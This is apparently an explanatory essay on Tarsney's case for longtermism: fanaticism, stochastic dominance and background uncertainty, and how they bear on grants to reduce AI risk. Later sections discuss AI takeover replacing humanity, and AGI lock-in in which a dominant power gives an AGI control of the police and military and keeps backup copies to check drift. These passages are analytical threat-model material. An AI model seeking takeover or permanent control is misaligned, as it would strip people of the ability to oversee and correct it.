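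Tarsney suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on tiny probabilities. His method is to list each option's possible payoffs from worst to best, remove the same amount of probability from both ends, and recalculate the expected values. If μ is the smallest amount removed from each end that changes which option is best, the choice has a score of 1 − 2μ. A score very close to 1 means that extreme and improbable outcomes determine which option is best.

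Tarsney thinks the grant's advantage could easily depend on a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, about the chance of tossing 60 heads in a row. A more optimistic donor might think $1 million reduces the risk by 10⁻⁷ and that settlement, high speeds, great stability and enormous value per star are each more likely than not. For her, the relevant probability might be 10⁻⁸ or more, about the chance of 27 heads in a row. He warns that these numbers are much less robust than his expected values.

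The measure also depends on how one describes the payoffs. Tarsney's figures count only the difference that the grant makes, but a donor could instead rank whole futures. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving without her help, and one in a million surviving civilizations settles the stars and becomes very stable, then such a future has a probability of about one in two million whichever grant she chooses. The existential-risk grant raises that probability very slightly. She would have to ignore the entire one-in-two-million chance before the grant lost its advantage, so her choice looks far less extreme by this standard.

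Friedman and colleagues argue that a donor who fully accepts fanaticism must also consider possibilities more far-fetched than Dyson spheres. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger promises to create an astronomical number of happy lives by magic if you hand over some money. You should give this at least some tiny probability, and the stranger can always make up for a low probability by promising more lives. If expected value decides everything, such promises matter more than whether humanity settles the stars, and so do religions that offer infinite rewards. The critics conclude that Tarsney's result requires a limited kind of fanaticism, in which you act on probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁸ but refuse the mugger. They expect most effective altruists to find even 10⁻¹⁸ far too low to act on.

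Each grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of success, so donors would have to make 50 trillion such grants to expect a single success. The common defence of maximising expected value, that gains and losses average out over many choices, therefore offers little support here.

Defenders of fanaticism, including Wilkinson, have better arguments, one of which proceeds in small steps. Exchanging a sure benefit for a 99% chance of a vastly greater one seems an improvement. So does cutting that chance to 99% of what it was in return for something vastly greater again. After about 3,100 such steps, the chance of winning is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the same as the grant's effect on survival. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better, the final gamble is better than the sure benefit.

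The philosopher Bradley Monton takes the opposite view and would ignore sufficiently small probabilities. But if each of 1,000 donors ignores any chance below 10⁻¹³, none of them will fund the existential-risk grant, although their combined effect on the probability would be 2 × 10⁻¹¹, well above the cutoff. Petra Kosonen has also shown that people who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off than if they had refused every trade.

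In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that anyone who refuses every gamble of this kind must give up one of three very plausible principles: that preferences should not run in a circle, that one should not choose an option that is plainly worse, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

Always choosing a sure extra life over a small shift in probability sometimes means choosing the worse lottery. Imagine a lottery with 100 equally likely results, which save 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 lives. You can either save one more life whatever the result or change only the worst result, from 1 life to 102. The first option gives results from 2 to 101. The second gives results from 2 to 100, plus 102, so it is better even though it changes only one result in a hundred. With a million results, the same reasoning favours changing one in a million.

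### Tarsney's middle view

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) builds a general theory of choice on this kind of comparison. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. In the example, changing the worst result dominates saving one more life. Tarsney proposes that a rational person must avoid dominated options but is otherwise free to choose.

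This seems to require almost nothing of a donor who considers only the effects of her choice. Public health gives the better chance of doing some good, and the existential-risk grant gives the better chance of doing an enormous amount, so neither dominates. But if she cares about the total value of the world, she must also consider everything that her choice does not affect, such as the welfare of past animals or of beings in distant galaxies. Tarsney calls her uncertainty about these things "background uncertainty". It means that the world's total value could take a great many possible values, and one option can then dominate another when it otherwise would not.

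Suppose a donor can take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. For any target level of total value, the gamble can raise the total to the target if the background falls short by up to two lives, and can drop it below the target if the background meets it with less than one life to spare. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If the donor is so uncertain about the background that nearby totals seem about equally likely, the gamble is more likely to help than to hurt at every level, so it dominates doing nothing.

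This works less well for small chances of large benefits. In one example, Tarsney supposes that the donor is 95% sure that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. An option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance, q, of saving two lives. It has positive expected value if q is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if q is above about 0.252. If the option could instead save 2,000 lives, it has positive expected value if q is above 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only if q is above about 0.003, 12 times as high.

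Tarsney finds that a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit dominates a sure benefit only if its probability is greater than, approximately, the sure benefit divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. Below that threshold, no increase in the prize can oblige anyone to take the gamble. Likewise, once the mugger's promise is improbable enough, promising more does not create an obligation to pay.

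Applied to the two grants, with 333 lives as the sure benefit, the rule requires the following background uncertainty:

| Chance that the existential-risk grant leads to a vast future | Width of the middle half of the background distribution needed, in lives |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²² |

Tarsney is confident that the width is at least 10⁹ lives and thinks it may be far larger. More than 10²¹ vertebrates may have lived on Earth, and we know little about whether their lives were good on balance. If their welfare counts for much, uncertainty about it might be enough for the middle row. The last row probably requires uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe, whose total size has no known upper limit.

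This is why Tarsney calls the choice between the two grants borderline. He thinks our background uncertainty is probably great enough that even someone who rejects fanaticism must choose the existential-risk grant when it has the higher expected value. But other reasonable estimates would leave her free to choose public health.

Under the theory, what a donor must do on Earth can depend on how unsure she is about places she will never affect. Tarsney acknowledges this strange consequence and defends it. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) objects that the theory leaves too many choices unsettled, and calls it "absurd" to replace expected value entirely with a rule under which neither of two options is rationally better unless one dominates the other. The objection has some force, since a donor who wants to know which of two grants is better learns only that she may choose either if neither dominates.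 However, *Infinite Ethics 101* sees a use for dominance as a backup when expected values fail.

Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* appeared in a journal in 2025, and his University of Toronto page lists a forthcoming paper on moral decisions under background uncertainty. In his recent work he holds that rational people may lean strongly towards or against fanaticism, as long as they avoid dominated options. He still expects background uncertainty to make them follow expected value in most real decisions, including many with quite small probabilities of success.

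## What the argument implies for reducing AI risk

Tarsney's worked example is research on pandemics, and he mentions AI only in passing. He notes that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might both help humanity survive the next 1,000 years and improve the lives of whoever is alive then. For simplicity, his models include only survival. This simplification suits a pandemic, but an AI catastrophe could leave AI systems behind.

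### Replacing humanity

Tarsney's target state requires only that the part of the universe we could reach contains an intelligent civilization. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no civilization, but an AI that killed or disempowered humanity might go on to build its own, which would arguably qualify. In that case, Tarsney's model, read literally, assigns no value to preventing an AI takeover, because the target state holds either way.

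MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, that an AI that took over would probably keep expanding its civilization. He concludes that longtermists have no long-term reason to prevent a takeover if they prefer any civilization to an empty universe but think it hopeless to predict which civilizations would be better.

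To apply Tarsney's model to AI, we have to redefine the target state as a civilization that humans guide. The terms v_e and v_s then become the difference in yearly value between a human-guided future and an AI-guided one. If the AI civilization would be 90% as good as ours, only a tenth of the original value is at stake. In the cubic growth model, the threshold for r then falls from 0.000135 to about 0.000076. In the Earth-only model, the grant is worth at most 0.6 valons, so public health is a better use of the money however rare nullifying events are. If the AI civilization would be full of suffering, more is at stake than in Tarsney's example. Preventing an AI civilization does harm if it would be better than ours.

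This makes the case for AI work depend on predicting whether an AI civilization would be worse than a human one, which is harder than predicting extinction. MacAskill suspects that most readers expect it to be worse, but he sees no strong reason to trust that judgement if they won't also say whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the long run. One could reply that human-guided futures resemble each other far more than they resemble an AI-guided one. He answers that human-guided futures probably still differ dramatically in value. Someone who cares about welfare has some reason to expect less of it from an AI that nobody managed to make care about it. But we have no forecasting record to help us judge how good such a civilization would be.

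MacAskill also thinks ordinary extinction may be less final than it seems. If other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization at more than 50%. If none rebuilt it, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our region. If these civilizations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction could be worth 75% less. This matters little for Tarsney's comparison because the replacements might take hundreds of millions of years to appear, and with r at 10⁻⁵, almost all of the grant's value arrives within a million years.

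Friedman and colleagues suggest that alignment may be a matter of degree, so research could make the future slightly better instead of adding a tiny chance of a perfect one. That would make the grant less of a gamble. But a donor would then need to estimate how much $1 million would improve the AI systems that developers actually build, and the grant would not improve them at all if developers ignored its findings.

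### How much risk $1 million removes

Tarsney's estimate of p, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, is deliberately low. For comparison, he cites Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity could cut the risk of extinction from biotechnology by at least 1% of its size. Depending on how large that risk is, this gives a p of between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The most optimistic figure he cites is from Benjamin Todd's *The case for reducing existential risks*, published in 2017 by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd estimated that $100 billion could reduce total extinction risk by one percentage point, or 10⁻⁷ per $1 million.

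| Estimate | p per $1 million | Earth-only model: existential-risk grant wins if r is below | Average time between events at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 83 million years |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, low | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 26 million years |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, high | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00048 | 2,100 years |
| Todd | 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 | 17 years |

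With Todd's figure, the grant is worth 10⁻⁷ × 6 × 10⁵/r, or 0.06/r valons, even if humanity never leaves Earth. It is therefore worth more than public health spending if r is below about 0.06 a year, which is almost nine times Rees's estimate of today's risk. Including settlement of other stars barely changes this threshold, so the case for the grant no longer depends on it. But Todd's figure covers only near-term risk. Once we include the risk over the rest of the first 1,000 years, the threshold falls to about 0.022 if that risk is 0.1% a year, and to 0.00006 if it is 50% per century.

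None of these estimates is specific to AI, and Tarsney warns against taking them too seriously. One reason to expect a higher p for AI is that the danger may come soon. Tarsney assumes that humanity would need all its labour for 1,000 years to become one percentage point safer. If 20 years were enough, p would be 50 times higher, or 10⁻¹². That is still 100,000 times lower than Todd's figure.

Estimates of the danger set a rough limit on p. According to Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, many experts put the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade at 0.3% or more. The base case in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of donations to the field, starts from about $410 million a year. If donors spent that much for ten years and eliminated a 0.3% risk entirely, the average reduction per $1 million would be about 7 × 10⁻⁷. At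 Todd's figure of 10⁻⁷, they would eliminate about a seventh of that risk, or only 0.4% of a 10% risk. His figure is therefore possible, but this calculation doesn't show whether the work succeeds.

Funding is also growing quickly. A 2026 overview on the funding platform Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. By then, the funder's main AI fund had also listed $240.6 million in grants for 2026, not counting a separate $160 million grant. The grant adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Tarsney expected early money to do more than average because so few people work on existential risk, but that argument becomes weaker for the next $1 million as the field grows.

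Humanity might also recover from a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it leads to an existential outcome. If a catastrophe has a 0.3% chance of happening and humanity would have a 90% chance of recovering, the existential risk from it is 0.03%. The paper also recommends comparing interventions by their effect on total risk, since preventing one catastrophe leaves the world exposed to others.

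Some critics deny that anyone can validly assign a probability to AI doom. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, hold this view because the scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms or attribute intentions to systems that cannot have them. Five others consider threats such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens more credible. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about the main arguments for AI risk may also weaken the case for longtermism, because longtermists often name AI as the leading existential risk this century.

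The evidence for any particular p is very weak. Friedman and colleagues point out that we can never observe what would have happened without the grant, and that people tend to overestimate the benefits of their own plans. This is a reason to distrust a conclusion that changes with the guess, although refusing to give a probability does not tell a donor what to do with $1 million.

Safety work may even increase the risk by speeding up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic and became standard practice in machine learning. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. These counts measure how widely the technique spread, not whether it did more to make AI safer or to speed up its development.

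A grant that reduces AI risk could lose its benefit if it also speeds up AI development slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra month of preparation before superintelligence reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A grant that lowers the risk by 10⁻⁷ then does net harm if it brings superintelligence forward by more than about four minutes. The same reasoning favours grants that delay dangerous systems. Tarsney's p already subtracts such harms in principle, but for AI those harms could determine whether p is positive.

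### If the danger never ends

In *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, Thorstad argues that high existential risk makes it less valuable to prevent a catastrophe now. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, surviving this century is worth 5v, because humanity can expect to get through only four more. If it is 0.1%, surviving is worth 1,000v.

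Now suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, the reduction adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v. If the risk is 0.1%, it adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, but that is worth 0.0001 × 1,000v, which is also 0.1v. The values are equal because a higher risk gives us more risk to remove but also shortens the future we would save.

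High risk weakens the case for reducing AI risk even more if civilization grows. When value grows with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's main model, the same 10% reduction is worth 60.5v at a risk of 20% per century and about 75 million v at 0.2%.

Longtermists who think the danger is very high therefore need it to fall soon. Thorstad calculates what a 10% reduction is worth if the risk is 20% per century during a time of perils and much lower afterwards, with no growth in value:

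| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He doubts that growing wisdom, economic growth or space settlement would reduce the risk fast enough. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but he thinks the largest risks come from new technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also direct one towards Earth.

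But even 0.1v is large by Tarsney's standard, because a century of civilization at its present scale is worth 60 million valons. If the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a $1 million grant reduces this century's risk by Todd's 10⁻⁷, the grant is worth 30 valons. With Tarsney's p, it is worth 0.000006 valons. On Thorstad's argument, the value of reducing risk is no longer astronomical, but whether public health is a better use of the money still depends on how much risk the money removes.

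Thorstad does not examine the way out of the time of perils that is most relevant to AI risk. He mentions in a footnote that AI could end the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Friedman and colleagues expect an aligned superintelligence to lower the rate of later extinction events, but they give no estimate. An AI powerful enough to destroy humanity might well be able to protect it. Humanity may also have to survive the creation of superintelligence only once, whereas nuclear war remains possible as long as the weapons exist.

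This hope requires the AI to stay aligned and to keep any rivals under control. It may also rely on the singularity hypothesis, the idea that machines could repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad argues against this hypothesis in a separate paper, which Harris summarises. If Thorstad is right, both AI takeover and rescue by AI become less likely, so his objection does not clearly favour either grant.

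### Whether AI could make values last

Tarsney thinks existential-risk work may have higher expected value than attempts to reform institutions or change values. Such changes seem relatively easy to undo, and someone else may achieve them later anyway, so r is probably higher for them. But he offers this as an intuition and does not estimate r.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could keep institutions stable for an extremely long time. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control over the police and the military. The power could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster would destroy them all, and reload the original to check later versions whenever they might have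 drifted from their original goals.

In the past, rulers died, their successors had different values, and new technology or foreign enemies overturned what earlier rulers had built. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove each of these causes of change. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. He estimates that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

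MacAskill also thinks lasting control could start with a short period of security. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to about 1.3 million years. If each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all 17 succeed is only 17%. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance rises to 81%. His argument therefore depends on control becoming more reliable as the periods get longer. He gives reasons to expect this, but nobody has yet run a government in this way.

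If he is right, Tarsney's contrast between survival and values largely disappears. The effects of work on who controls AI and what goals it has could then last as long as the effects of preventing extinction, but so could the effects of a mistake. A donor would have to predict which values will still be good after a million years, and a stable dictatorship could be among the worst outcomes.

Tarsney concedes that, without lock-in, civilization might survive for a very long time without staying good. If it shifted between good and bad political systems or moral norms, ensuring its survival could have an expected value close to zero. He finds this somewhat implausible, because the good and bad periods would have to cancel out almost exactly, but he thinks the worry deserves investigation.

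His reply is less convincing when the target state is a human-guided civilization. Human-guided and AI-guided civilizations might both change so much that, after 10,000 years, it no longer matters which one came first. For example, competition for resources might push them towards the same way of life. Preventing an AI takeover would then have no lasting value, even if both civilizations were good on average and nothing cancelled out.

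### Counting only people alive today

In the dialogue by Friedman and colleagues, the sceptic asks why anyone needs to discuss the year 3000 if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades. She counts 7 billion people with an average of 40 healthy years left, which makes 280 billion QALYs (the dialogue gives 28 billion, which is ten times too small). Tarsney's public health grant yields 10,000 QALYs, so saving everyone is worth 28 million such grants. A grant that reduces the risk of everyone dying soon by one in 28 million, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸, therefore does as much good as the public health grant, even if we count only people alive today.

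This calculation does not estimate what AI safety work achieves. The number of life years is fairly secure, since *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* arrives at 247 billion, which gives almost the same break-even point. But that paper assumes a 1% extinction risk this century and that $1 billion a year would reduce it by a hundredth of its size. The average cost is then $9,200 per life year, compared with $100 for Tarsney's public health grant. With Todd's figure of a 10⁻⁷ reduction in extinction risk for $1 million, the same money saves 28,000 QALYs in expectation, which is more than public health achieves, even without counting future generations.

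The break-even point rises if the catastrophe comes later, because people alive today will have fewer years left. If it comes in 20 years, the required reduction is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁸. The break-even point also rises if a takeover would leave many people alive. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to present people, and his argument about persistent danger does not weaken that justification. The calculation also does not depend on what kind of civilization an AI would build afterwards.

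Governments can justify spending on a much smaller reduction in risk. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. It also argues that democratic governments cannot rely on the longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

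Tarsney's philanthropist faces a stricter test than the government does, because public health programmes save lives cheaply. If a $1 million safety project saves one American life in expectation, its benefits are ten times its cost by the government's standard, but she could have saved 333 lives by giving the same money to those programmes.
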